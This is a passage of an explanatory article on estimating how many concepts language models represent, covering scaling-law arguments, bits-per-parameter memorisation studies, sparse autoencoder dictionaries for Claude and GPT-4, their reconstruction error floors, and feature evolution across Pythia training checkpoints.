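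This challenges counting units from loss curves, but it isn't evidence that large and small models have the same concepts. The model has to be able to output every token in a fixed vocabulary, so the number of features in this test could not have grown. Liu and colleagues also left out the transformer layers, where a model would compute new features, and didn't study how the loss depends on data.

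Their paper also shows that a depends heavily on how researchers fit the curve. For Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, Liu and colleagues use a parameter exponent of 0.35, more than four times the figure for Pythia. The Chinchilla fit separates out the loss that no increase in size would remove, which makes the exponent larger. If a were 0.35, ten times the data would give 5.5 times the quanta instead of about 8.

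*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for data without any discrete units. It starts from the fact that the correlation between tokens in a text weakens with the distance n between them, falling as n^−β. A training set of P tokens gives an estimate of this correlation with an error of about 1/√P, so a model can detect the correlation only where n^−β is larger than 1/√P. The longest useful context therefore grows as P^(1/(2β)).

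A longer context makes the next token easier to predict. The uncertainty that remains after n tokens of context approaches its minimum as n^−γ, and substituting the longest useful context for n gives

L − L∞ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β))

For example, if β were 1, a model trained on a hundred times as much data could use a context ten times as long. Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 for TinyStories, a collection of simple machine-written stories, and at that value the excess loss would then fall by about half. They measured γ = 0.265 for a collection of Wikipedia articles. When they trained GPT-2 and LLaMA-style models from scratch on both collections, the loss fell at close to the predicted rate, with no constants adjusted to fit.

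The derivation assumes that a model learns short-range patterns quickly enough for the length of usable context to be the main limit, and the tests cover only these two fairly small collections. The derivation doesn't rule out discrete units, since learning to use a longer context could itself mean learning many separate skills. But if the exponent follows from correlations between tokens, a smooth scaling law is poor evidence that models learn in countable pieces. Cagnetta and colleagues also cite proofs that the quantization picture holds in some simple systems, including the subtask experiment described above. They also cite work by Barkeshli and colleagues in which power laws appeared although the data had no power law built in.

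### How much each parameter can store

Researchers can avoid deciding what counts as one concept by measuring information in bits. One bit is the information in a fair coin toss, and identifying one of 300 equally likely items takes log₂ 300, or about 8.2, bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented people and gave each a random birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and gender. They wrote short biographies of these people from sentence templates. The birth date carries about 16 bits because there were 67,200 possible dates, and the university carries 8.2 bits. The six attributes total 47.6 bits per person.

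They trained GPT-2 models from scratch on only these biographies and worked out from the prediction loss how many of the bits each model had stored. For example, a model that gives the right university a probability of one half lacks 1 of the 8.2 bits. The models had between 1 million and 500 million parameters, and the data covered between 10,000 and 10 million people.

When each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, the best models stored at least 2 bits per parameter and none stored more than 2.3. The shape of the network made little difference, and the result was about the same even without MLP layers. The facts about ten million people contain about 516 million bits, including 4 bits for each person's name, so at 2 bits per parameter a model would need roughly 260 million parameters to store them. After further training, the models could answer questions such as when a person was born,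 which shows they had learned more than the wording.

Capacity depended heavily on how many times a fact appeared in training, which Allen-Zhu and Li call its exposures. At 100 exposures, capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When they added seven junk tokens for every useful one, models at 100 exposures stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without the junk. At 1,000 exposures, the junk reduced capacity only about 1.3-fold. Real training text contains many facts that appear far fewer than 100 times, so 2 bits per parameter is better read as a ceiling for clean, often-repeated facts than as an estimate of what a commercial model has stored.

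In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens, which contained no facts. Each token came from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it carried 11 bits and a sequence carried 704. Nothing about one sequence helps to predict another, so a model can do better than chance only by memorising. The researchers measured the amount memorised as the reduction in the number of bits needed to encode the data when the model is used.

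As Morris and colleagues enlarged the dataset, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at a limit nearly proportional to the number of parameters. Models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters stored an average of about 3.5 bits per parameter with 16-bit numbers and 3.8 with 32-bit numbers. They quote a rounded figure of 3.6. One model with 6.9 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the equivalent of 36,000 complete sequences. Since training may not find the best possible weights, they regard these figures as lower bounds on capacity.

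*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports a newer, similar experiment, with 96 runs training transformers of six widths to memorise random labels. Capacity was again roughly proportional to the number of parameters, but a straight-line fit gave a much smaller constant, 0.78 bits per parameter.

| Source | Data to store | Conditions | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 1,000 exposures | 2 |
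| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 exposures | 1 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Invented biographies | 100 exposures, seven parts junk | about 0.05 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 16-bit numbers | 3.5 |
| Morris and colleagues | Random tokens | 32-bit numbers | 3.8 |
| *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* | Random labels | Six model widths | 0.78 |

The proportionality to parameters held in all three sets of experiments, but the value of the constant depends on what the models store and how long they train. Quoting the constant to two digits for a commercial model therefore makes little sense.

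All of these models were small. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for a similar relationship in 93 published models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, using about 1,300 factual questions ranging from well known to very obscure. The share of questions answered correctly rose steadily with the logarithm of model size, and size accounted for 91 percent of the variation. Newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although they had improved greatly on reasoning tests. One would expect this if obscure facts take a fixed amount of space and can't be worked out from anything else.

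However, Li dropped questions that a stronger reference model got wrong and a weaker one got right, which probably makes the relationship with size look tidier than it is. A score on a chosen set of questions also doesn't give the total number of facts a model stores.

### From bits to concepts

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters, such as Meta's Llama 3 70B, could store 140 billion bits. Nobody knows how many bits a concept takes, so this capacity can't be converted into a number of concepts.

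If a concept takes 12 bits, enough to pick one item out of 4,096, the model would have room for about 12 billion concepts. Twelve bits is a little more than the 9 bits that Li estimates for the year an institution was founded.

Now suppose each concept needs its own direction in the residual stream, with one weight for each of the 8,192 dimensions. At 2 bits per weight, a concept takes 16,384 bits, and the model has room for about 8.5 million concepts. The two estimates differ by a factor of about 1,400, far more than the fourfold uncertainty in how many bits a parameter stores (1 to 4).

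Either estimate of the capacity a concept needs could be right. A minor variation on an existing concept might need only a few bits, because the model could build it mostly from directions it already has. But a concept that several layers have to detect and act on might need many more weights than a single direction provides.

Allen-Zhu and Li knew exactly how many bits their biographies contained, but there is still no single number of concepts in them. The ten million invented people could count as ten million concepts, but the data combine only about 3,000 parts: the pieces of names, dates, places, universities, fields of study and employers. Most of the 516 million bits record which parts go with which person. A model could store more and more facts of this kind without acquiring any new concepts other than the people themselves.

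Memorisation capacity is even further from a count of concepts, because it measures what a model stores when there is nothing general to learn. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on ordinary text memorised individual passages until their capacity ran out, then began to learn patterns shared between passages. At their estimated capacity per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can store about 29 billion bits. Developers have trained a model of that size on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about one bit for every 520 tokens. Such a model must use most of its capacity for things that recur in many texts, as concepts do, and the experiments on random data don't show how much space these recurring things take.

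Some interpretability researchers argue informally, without counting bits, that the number of things a model can store is proportional to the square of its residual stream's width, d. They reason that the number of entries in a layer's weight matrices is proportional to d², and that what a network can store is proportional to its number of weights. For a width of 8,192, d² is about 67 million. Adler and Shavit proved an upper limit on the number of features one layer can compute, which also grows almost as fast as d².

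The weakness of this argument is that it doesn't give the constant. Llama 3 70B has about 1,040 parameters for each of those 67 million things, or 13 if only one of its 80 layers counts. At 2 bits per parameter, using the 67 million figure amounts to assuming that each thing takes about 2,100 bits in the whole model, or 26 bits in a single layer. The argument is more useful for estimating growth. In the Chinchilla models, according to Liu and colleagues, the number of parameters rises as width to the power 2.52, because larger models are deeper as well as wider. A model with ten times the parameters is therefore about 2.5 times as wide, and its d² is about 6 times as large, whereas the quantization model predicts ten times as many quanta in the model as a whole.

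In the toy networks that Liu and colleagues trained, the number of strongly represented features also depended on the square of the width. It was close to m²/2 for a width of m, because at most m(m + 1)/2 vectors in m dimensions can all have the same overlap with one another. The networks also represented the rarer features, but with more interference, so m²/2 wasn't a limit on how many they held. For a width of 8,192, m²/2 is about 34 million. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet is also that size, but this isn't evidence for the geometrical argument, because Anthropic chose the dictionary size and hasn't published the model's width.

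## Dictionaries with millions of features

The idea that a language model holds millions of concepts comes mostly from dictionaries that Anthropic and OpenAI trained in 2024. Both companies scaled up a method that had worked the year before on a one-layer model.

### The one-layer model of 2023

Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of several sizes on the 512 MLP neurons of their one-layer model. The smallest had 512 latents, one per neuron, and the largest had 131,072, or 256 per neuron. They looked most closely at one with 4,096 latents. In a sample of 100 million examples, 168 of those latents never became active and another 292 were active less than once in a million. Excluding both groups left 3,636 latents to study.

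Latents could reflect patterns in the text rather than anything the model has learned. To check this, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices and trained a dictionary on the scrambled model. Many of its latents were active on a single token, such as "span" or "nature", and the rest were active on seemingly arbitrary bits of text. Much of the structure in the original dictionary must therefore come from what the model learned in training.

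Bricken and colleagues also replaced the layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. The dictionary with 4,096 latents preserved 79 percent of the layer's contribution to prediction, and the one with 131,072 latents and a weaker sparsity penalty preserved 94.5 percent. They warn that these percentages don't reliably indicate how many features are missing, because they expect a long tail in which each further improvement takes more features than the last.

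### Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, but only to the residual stream at its middle layer. They expected to find abstract concepts there, and the residual stream has fewer dimensions than an MLP layer, so training the dictionary takes less compute. The residual stream also adds up the outputs of all earlier layers, so a feature that several of those layers compute jointly should appear in one place.

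They trained three dictionaries:

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Alive latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest dictionary has 29 million more latents than the middle one but only 9 million more alive ones. The layer may have had few features left to find, or training may have failed to make use of most of the extra latents. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the number of dead latents.

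In all three dictionaries, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token. The copies reproduced at least 65 percent of the variance, which is the activations' variation around their average.

Some latents affect the model's behaviour. One latent in the smallest dictionary was active on bugs in Python, C and Scheme code but not on spelling mistakes in English prose. When Templeton and colleagues forced it to a high value, the model reported an error in code that had none. When they forced it to a large negative value and gave the model faulty code, the model predicted the output the code would have produced without the bug.

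The dictionaries also depend on the text used to train them. That text resembled the data Anthropic had trained Claude on, but it contained no images and no conversations in the format of Claude's chats with users. Some latents responded to images anyway, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. A concept that the model uses mainly in conversations with users might still have no latent.

### GPT-4

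Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens, using activations from a layer five-sixths of the way through GPT-4. They cut the text into passages of 64 tokens, so concepts that depend on a longer context would rarely have appeared.

Their autoencoder kept only the k highest-scoring latents for each token, a rule called TopK. This lets the researcher set the sparsity directly instead of adjusting a penalty until the sparsity looks right. The drawback is that every token gets exactly k latents, however simple or complicated it is.

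In a TopK dictionary, each token activates k of n latents, so the average latent is active on a fraction k/n of tokens. For k = 32 and n = 16 million, that is one token in 500,000. Doubling the dictionary size while keeping k fixed makes it one in a million, whatever the model represents. The rarity of the average latent in a large dictionary is therefore not by itself evidence that the model has that many rare concepts.

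Gao and colleagues found that up to 90 percent of latents could die without countermeasures. To prevent this, they started each latent's encoder direction the same as its decoder direction. They also added a second training goal that used dead latents to help rebuild the part of the activations that the main autoencoder had missed, so that these latents could become useful. In the final dictionary, only 7 percent of latents were dead.

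GPT-4's dictionary therefore had about 15 million alive latents, more than the 12 million in a Claude dictionary twice its size. This suggests that a training problem caused many of the 22 million dead latents in Claude's dictionary. It doesn't show that GPT-4 has more concepts, because OpenAI's training pushed latents to stay above the threshold that defines them as alive.

### Open dictionaries and later work

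Much of the later work uses open models because outside researchers can't inspect the activations of Claude or GPT-4. Llama Scope is a public set of dictionaries for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, and Gemma Scope is a similar set from Google DeepMind for its Gemma 2 models. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses both to study what autoencoders leave out.

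Llama Scope has dictionaries of about 32,000 and 131,000 latents for each layer. The larger dictionaries contain about 4.2 million latents in total across the model's 32 layers. This total isn't comparable with Claude's 34 million, which all belong to one layer. A concept that the model carries through several layers could be counted several times in the Llama Scope total.

Gemma Scope offers dictionaries in seven sizes, from about 16,000 to one million latents, for a single layer of the larger Gemma model. Google DeepMind has since released a successor, Gemma Scope 2, for the newer Gemma 3 models. In 2025, Anthropic traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku using a dictionary of 30 million latents spread over all of the model's layers. None of these later dictionaries has more latents for a single layer than the 2024 dictionary, which had 34 million.

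### Researchers choose the size

Researchers chose these sizes; they did not measure how many features the models contain. The three Claude sizes are powers of two (2²⁰, 2²² and 2²⁵), which are convenient for computing. The seven Gemma Scope sizes are all for the same layer of the same model, which can't contain both 16,000 and one million features in total.

In practice, a dictionary's size depends largely on how much compute is available. The compute needed to train an autoencoder is roughly proportional to the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps. Templeton and colleagues trained many smaller autoencoders to find the best split between the two. As compute increased, the optimal numbers of latents and steps both rose as power laws, with latents rising somewhat faster. They used these curves to choose how long to train the largest dictionary. With more compute, the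 same method would have led to a larger one.

Gao and colleagues also measured how much text an autoencoder needs before further training stops helping. For GPT-4, the amount grew roughly as n^0.65, where n is the number of latents. Ten times as many latents therefore needed about 4.5 times as many tokens, leaving each latent with less than half as many examples to learn from. They point out that this trend cannot continue indefinitely, because the number of examples per latent would approach zero.

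Both companies said their dictionaries were probably far too small. Templeton and colleagues thought it "quite likely" that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than the model contains, and they had no estimate of the total. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024), a summary for a general audience, suggests that a full map of a leading model may need "billions or trillions of features". It gives no calculation for this range, which spans a factor of a thousand.

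### How many of the latents make sense

A count of alive latents includes some that nobody can interpret. For the one-layer model, one of the authors scored how interpretable latents and neurons were from samples of text that activated them, without knowing which of the two he was scoring. He drew the samples evenly from weak to strong activations, because a neuron that responds to several things can seem to have a single meaning when judged only by its strongest responses. A score above 8 meant a latent was quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant he couldn't even guess what the neuron represented.

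This test was careful but small, with 412 samples from 162 latents and neurons. Bricken and colleagues also ran a larger, automated test. They asked a language model, Claude, to describe what each latent or neuron responded to, and then to use that description to predict which tokens it would make more likely to come next. Claude was correct 74 percent of the time for latents and 58 percent for neurons, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

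Templeton and colleagues similarly compared 100 random latents with 100 random neurons of Claude 3 Sonnet, and the latents again did significantly better. For a few latents chosen as clear examples, a model also rated how well about 1,000 pieces of activating text matched the proposed description. Text that activated a latent strongly nearly always matched, but text that activated it weakly often didn't. The Golden Gate Bridge latent, for instance, was weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

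These tests mostly check whether the concept is present when the latent is active. They don't establish whether the latent is active whenever the concept is present, which Templeton and colleagues found harder to measure. This second property matters more for someone who wants to use the list to show that a concept is absent from a text.

A description can also be too broad and still score well. Gao and colleagues discuss a latent that activates at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "the word *stop*" scores highly because it covers all of these cases, even though the latent is inactive for most uses of the word. This problem grows as dictionaries get larger and their latents become more specific.

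To catch such mistakes with little compute, Gao and colleagues used short token patterns to describe latents and calculated each pattern's precision and recall. Precision is the share of the pattern's matches on which the latent is active, and recall is the share of the latent's activity that the pattern catches. Precision was 97 percent and recall was 56 percent in one of their good examples, compared with 6 and 5 percent in a bad one. A low score doesn't prove that a latent is meaningless, since token patterns can't express an idea such as sarcasm.

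Gao and colleagues reported that most latents in their dictionaries for GPT-2 small, an older and much smaller model, seemed interpretable. For GPT-4, a large fraction of randomly chosen activations didn't fit a single clear meaning. OpenAI said that many of the 16 million latents in its GPT-4 dictionary had no clear pattern or were sometimes active on unrelated text. Neither company published the percentage of its large dictionary that people could interpret, so there is no good way to estimate how many recognisable concepts the 12 or 15 million alive latents represent.

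### What the copy loses

If a dictionary contained everything the model represents at a layer, replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's copy would leave the model's predictions unchanged. In GPT-4, this replacement preserves 98.2 percent of the model's performance by one measure, but by another it makes GPT-4 about as good as a model trained with 10 percent of the compute.

The 98.2 percent figure compares the copy with setting every activation in the layer to zero, which erases everything the model has computed about the text so far. This baseline is so bad that almost any copy looks good against it. In an invented example, the model's loss is normally 2.00, but it is 12.00 with the zeros and 2.18 with the copy. The copy then recovers 9.82 of the 10 points of loss that the zeros add, or 98.2 percent.

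An increase from 2.00 to 2.18 would be serious for a language model, because loss falls slowly as developers spend more on training. Gao and colleagues therefore estimated that training a model with the same loss as GPT-4 running on the copy would take a tenth of the compute used to train GPT-4 itself. This comparison is more informative, and it makes the copy look much worse. It also covers a replacement at only one layer.

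It doesn't follow that 90 percent of GPT-4's concepts are missing from the dictionary. If a developer divides compute evenly between model size and data, a model with a tenth of the compute has about a third of the parameters. The quantization model predicts that the number of learned units grows in proportion to parameters, so the smaller model would also have about a third of the units. This is only a loose analogy, because the copy may have many small errors rather than missing concepts.

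The 79 percent for the one-layer model isn't comparable with the 98.2 percent for GPT-4 either. Bricken and colleagues replaced only the output of the MLP neurons, so their baseline kept everything that reached the model's output by other routes. The GPT-4 baseline sets the whole residual stream to zero, which does far more damage.

### The scaling law and its floor

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders of many sizes on GPT-4 and fitted a formula to the reconstruction error. With n latents in total and k active per token, the error E is

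E(n, k) = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

E is a fraction of the error one would get by always guessing the average activations. For k = 32, the formula simplifies to

E ≈ 1.49n^−0.163 + 0.20

The part that depends on n falls by about 31 percent each time the dictionary becomes ten times larger. The 0.20 stays the same however large the dictionary gets, and researchers call this constant the irreducible loss. The formula gives the following errors for different sizes:

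| Latents (n) | Error at k = 32 | Error at k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 36% | 28% |
| 16 million | 30% | 23% |
| 1 billion | 25% | 20% |
| 1 trillion | 22% | 18% |
| No limit | 20% | 18% |

If the formula held at these sizes, a dictionary with a trillion latents would still miss about a fifth of the variation. The last two rows for n describe dictionaries far larger than anyone has trained, so they only show what the fitted curve implies. The formula describes autoencoders that have finished training, but OpenAI didn't have the compute to finish training its 16-million-latent dictionary.

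The error floor can't apply to every possible dictionary. With unlimited latents, an autoencoder could assign one to every point in activation space and reconstruct each token's activations almost perfectly with a single active latent, though such a dictionary would be useless as a list of concepts. Gao and colleagues therefore expected no floor at first, but the formula fitted much better with one. Over the range of sizes they tested, larger dictionaries hardly improved the reconstruction of some part of the activations.

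Part of the activations may have little structure, and in the extreme case may be random noise. In a test on random noise with 768 dimensions, using ten times as many latents reduced the error by only about 9 percent. For real activations from GPT-2 small, which have a similar number of dimensions, the same increase reduced it by about 45 percent. If real activations contained some noise, the error from that part would shrink so slowly that the total error would appear to level off above zero.

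### Could the remainder be rare features?

A simpler explanation is that the dictionaries are still too small and the missing part consists of very rare features. Chris Olah and Adam Jermyn, who both worked on Anthropic's dictionaries, proposed this in July 2024. There is good evidence that such features exist. Larger Claude dictionaries had latents for rarer concepts, and even the largest seemed to lack latents for some concepts the model had clearly learned, including about 40 percent of London's boroughs.

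Rare features could in principle account for a remainder of this size. Suppose a layer has a billion features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and each contributes equally to the activations when present. A dictionary of the 12 million most common features would then miss about 21 percent of all feature activity. Each missing feature would almost never appear, but there would be so many that a token with dozens of active features would usually have several of them.

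In this simple version, Zipf's law implies that every eightfold increase in the dictionary's size should cover about the same extra share of activity, roughly 10 percentage points in this example. The error should therefore keep falling by equal steps until the dictionary contains every feature. But when Engels and colleagues measured the error on Gemma, the steps became smaller.

They compared dictionaries for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, all with about 60 latents active per token. The share of variance that a dictionary of W latents left unexplained followed the curve

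0.186 + 2.708W^−0.317

On this curve, going from 16,000 to 131,000 latents reduces the unexplained share by about 6 percentage points. A further eightfold increase, to one million, reduces it by only about 3 points. This counts against the simple version of the rare-feature explanation but doesn't rule out other versions. Learning rare features takes a lot of training text, so the larger dictionaries may have failed to learn many that they had room for.

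### Errors that a larger dictionary may not remove

Engels and colleagues also tried to separate the missing part into components. They ran the open models on 300 passages and kept about 247,000 activations. For each autoencoder, they subtracted its copy from the original activations to get the error. They used 150,000 of the activations and their errors to fit a linear map, which predicts each number in the error as a weighted sum of the numbers in the activation. They tested the map on the rest.

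If an autoencoder failed to learn some directions, the activations along them would end up in the error, and a linear map could predict them. Engels and colleagues call the predictable part linear error and the rest nonlinear error. The linear map predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the error's variance, depending on the model, layer and dictionary, which was much more than the researchers had expected.

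The nonlinear part stayed about the same size as the dictionaries grew. For layer 20 of Gemma it was about 12 percent of the total variance, from the smallest dictionary to the largest. Combining this with the fitted curve gives the following breakdown, in which the last row is an extrapolation to the size of Claude's largest dictionary:

| Latents | Shrinks as the dictionary grows | Linear error that remains | Nonlinear error | Total unexplained |
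|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 12.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 31% |
| 131,000 | 6.5% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 25% |
| 1 million | 3.3% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 22% |
| 34 million | 1.1% | 6.4% | 12.2% | 20% |

Engels and colleagues interpret the shrinking part as features that the dictionary hasn't learned yet. If they are right, most of what the million-latent dictionary misses would also be missing from a larger one. However, the nonlinear error was observed to stay constant in middle layers. In other layers it fell somewhat as dictionaries grew, although there were too few dictionaries to be sure.

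A poor encoder doesn't seem to be the main cause of the nonlinear error. An encoder quickly estimates which latents are present, and a slower search can often find a better combination of latents from the same dictionary. Engels and colleagues tried such a search, which reduced the total unexplained variance by 3 to 5 percent but barely changed the nonlinear part.

Engels and colleagues also checked whether the nonlinear error contains ordinary features by training one new autoencoder on the linear error and another on the nonlinear error. The first left about 54 percent of the variance unexplained, and the second left about 59 percent. Latents from the first also scored about 5 percentage points higher on an automated interpretability test. These differences were in the direction they expected, but small. The second autoencoder still explained about 41 percent of the variance in the nonlinear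 error, which could well contain some of the missing features.

Nonlinear error may also include features that the dictionary is missing. The models in this study have fewer than 5,000 dimensions per layer, and in superposition many features share them. A linear map can't fully separate a rare, missing feature from common ones that use the same dimensions, so part of that feature would count as nonlinear error even if the model represented it as an ordinary direction.

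Whatever it consists of, the nonlinear error matters for the model's predictions. When Engels and colleagues added either part of the error back to the copy, the predictions improved roughly in proportion to the size of that part. Some of the nonlinear error is also related to what the model computed just before. Dictionaries for the components feeding into layer 20 each predicted between 4 and 14 percent of it.

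Part of the floor comes from the limit on how many latents can be active at once. If 100 features are present on a token and an autoencoder can use only 60 latents, it will miss something even if its dictionary contains all 100. Both studies found that allowing more active latents reduced the part of the error that larger dictionaries didn't remove. In the GPT-4 formula, though, raising k from 32 to 128 lowers the floor only from 20 to 18 percent, so the limit probably isn't the whole explanation.

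## Comparisons across model sizes and training checkpoints

Researchers can apply the same method to two models and see which seems to have more features, even without a reliable count for either. Some have compared finished models of different sizes, and others have compared checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save at intervals during training.

### The GPT-4 family

Gao and colleagues trained autoencoders on increasingly large models that share GPT-4's architecture and training setup. With k fixed at 32, larger subject models needed more latents to reach the same reconstruction error. The error also fell more slowly as the dictionary grew, so the scaling exponent was worse.

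We would expect both results if larger models have more features. For example, if a small model had one million features and a large one had ten million, a dictionary with one million latents could cover every feature in the small model but only the most common tenth of those in the large one.

Larger models are normally also wider, however, and width alone could produce both results. Suppose the activations were pure noise and contained no features. An autoencoder describes each token by picking k of its n latents, which conveys at most k log₂ n bits, plus the latents' strengths. Information theory sets a limit on how well R bits can describe d independent random numbers: the error is at least 2^(−2R/d) of their variance. With R = k log₂ n, the best possible error falls as

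n^(−2k/d)

For pure noise with k = 32 and d = 768, ten times as many latents could reduce the error by at most 17 percent. At twice the width, the exponent halves and the same increase could reduce the error by at most 9 percent. The wider model would need more latents even though neither model has any features. Real activations are far from pure noise, but they may contain some noise, which would be harder to reconstruct in a wider model.

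A larger model may also have more features active on each token, in which case 32 latents would leave out more of what it represents, even if its full set of features is no larger. It might also represent some concepts as curves or other shapes that take several latents to cover. The comparison is therefore decent evidence that larger models need larger dictionaries, but only suggestive evidence that they hold more concepts.

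### Neurons that several models share

In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) counted MLP neurons, so they did not have to choose a dictionary size. They used four families of open models (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5) with about 100 million to 30 billion parameters. They paired models of similar size from different families, ran both on the same ten million or so tokens, and correlated the activity of every neuron in one model with that of every neuron in the other. They counted two neurons as a match if each was the other's most strongly correlated counterpart.

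The number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent of about 0.5 to 0.7. The models ranged from about 40,000 neurons to 2 million. At these exponents, that 50-fold increase would multiply the number of matched neurons by 7 to 15, while their share of all neurons would fall. Untrained networks had very few matches and showed no trend with size, so the growth doesn't come simply from having more neurons to choose from.

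Shared neurons also became more selective in larger models. Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity by how strongly a neuron's output weights pointed towards a small set of vocabulary tokens. On average, this measure rose with model size for shared neurons and stayed near zero for the others. In larger Pythia models, the text that activated shared neurons most strongly was more often code or mathematics. All the Pythia models were trained on the same mixture of data and the same number of tokens, so extra exposure to code can't explain the shift.

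Dravid and colleagues used a single neuron in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to pick JavaScript functions out of a collection in several programming languages. The neuron, which was shared between models and responded very specifically to JavaScript, scored 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that combines precision and recall. A JavaScript neuron that wasn't shared scored 0.09.

These results show that larger models have more neurons devoted to one recognisable thing, but not that they have more concepts. A smaller model can already store a concept in superposition, and the concept can then gain its own neuron in a larger model. Dravid and colleagues propose an explanation that illustrates this. They assume that the feature at rank r has importance r^−β, and that isolating it in a neuron to degree sᵣ is worth r^−β log(1 + sᵣ). The total isolation available is proportional to the number of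 neurons, N.

In the best allocation, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any. This requires r^−β/(1 + sᵣ) to be the same for all of them, so

1 + sᵣ = (r₀/r)^β

where r₀ is the rank at which isolation runs out. Adding up sᵣ over all ranks to r₀ gives a total roughly proportional to r₀^β. Since this total is also proportional to N, the number of isolated features grows as N^(1/β). The measured exponents imply that β is between about 1.4 and 2. At β = 2, a model with four times as many neurons would isolate twice as many features.

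Dravid and colleagues assume that the total number of features grows at least in proportion to the number of neurons. Their data don't test this assumption. As long as some features remain in superposition, the formula for r₀ is the same whether the total grows or stays fixed.

A fixed list of concepts has a similar limitation. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) describe models that their company, Guide Labs, trained to use a library of more than 33,000 concepts. As training compute rose over three orders of magnitude, the models predicted these concepts more accurately, and their internal directions matched the concept labels more closely. This is evidence that models trained with more compute represent a fixed set of concepts better. But the library stayed the same, so its size doesn't measure how many concepts the models had.

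### One dictionary for many checkpoints

Checkpoints of a single model all have the same width, but if researchers trained a separate autoencoder on each one, they would still have to work out which latents correspond. To avoid this, *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) used a crosscoder, which has one set of latents for all checkpoints but separate encoder and decoder weights for each.

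For a given token, the crosscoder takes the activations from every checkpoint, a¹ to aᵀ, and computes one strength fᵢ for each latent. It then uses these same strengths to rebuild the activations at each checkpoint t:

fᵢ = σ(eᵢ¹·a¹ + eᵢ²·a² + … + eᵢᵀ·aᵀ + bᵢ)

âᵗ = f₁d₁ᵗ + f₂d₂ᵗ + … + fₙdₙᵗ + offset

Here eᵢᵗ and dᵢᵗ are latent i's encoder and decoder directions at checkpoint t, and σ sets weak values to zero. The decoder directions can have any length, and the sparsity penalty depends on fᵢ multiplied by the length of dᵢᵗ. So if a latent doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint's activations, training shrinks its decoder direction there almost to zero. The length of dᵢᵗ across checkpoints shows when the feature was present and how strong it was.

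As a check, Ge and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from each checkpoint's activations whether a latent was active. The probe's error tended to be smaller when the latent's decoder vector was longer, with an average correlation of −0.87.

The study covered the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 of the 154 published checkpoints. Most latents followed one of two patterns. Some were present in the randomly initialised model, weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. The others began to form mainly around step 1,000 and peaked at various later times. Step 1,000 comes after about 2 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of Pythia's training.

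Before about step 1,000, the models were mostly learning how often single tokens and pairs of tokens occur, and the loss came close to the lowest value these statistics allow. Around that step, the directions of most features also became nearly perpendicular to their earlier ones, and afterwards they rotated slowly. Ge and colleagues found the same turning point in two more Pythia-160M models with different random seeds, in a GPT-2 model, and when they trained the crosscoder on a different collection of text.

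Most features that formed during training persisted. Ge and colleagues report that these features were present at more than 60 percent of the checkpoints. That figure understates their persistence because 11 of the 32 checkpoints come early in training, before step 1,000. A feature that appeared at step 1,000 and never vanished would be present at only 21 checkpoints, or 66 percent.

More complex features tended to appear later. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 for a single word to 5 for a theme that connects varied contexts. The ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with the time when each feature was strongest, so timing accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in them. The pattern was clearer for some known types of feature. Features that depend on the preceding token appeared around training steps 1,000 to 5,000, while those that detect a repeated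 sequence appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) found that Pythia-1B's features kept changing after its test accuracy had levelled off. It compared the model after 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens. Early features included detectors for word fragments, such as "-ans" in "vans", while later ones responded to more abstract groups, such as nouns derived from verbs.

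### Does the number level off?

Ge and colleagues' closest measure to a running count of features is total dimensionality, which reflects how much of the layer the features occupy. A feature has a dimensionality of 1 if its direction is perpendicular to all the others, and less if it overlaps with them. Each of the three clock-face arrows has a dimensionality of 2/3, so their total is 2, the number of dimensions in the plane.

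In Pythia-160M, the total dimensionality of the features fell early in training and then rose to about 70 percent of the layer's 768 dimensions. This total can't show whether the number of features levelled off, because it can never exceed the number of dimensions, and a model could keep adding features after it stopped rising. For example, five arrows in a pentagon have a total dimensionality of 2, the same as two perpendicular arrows.

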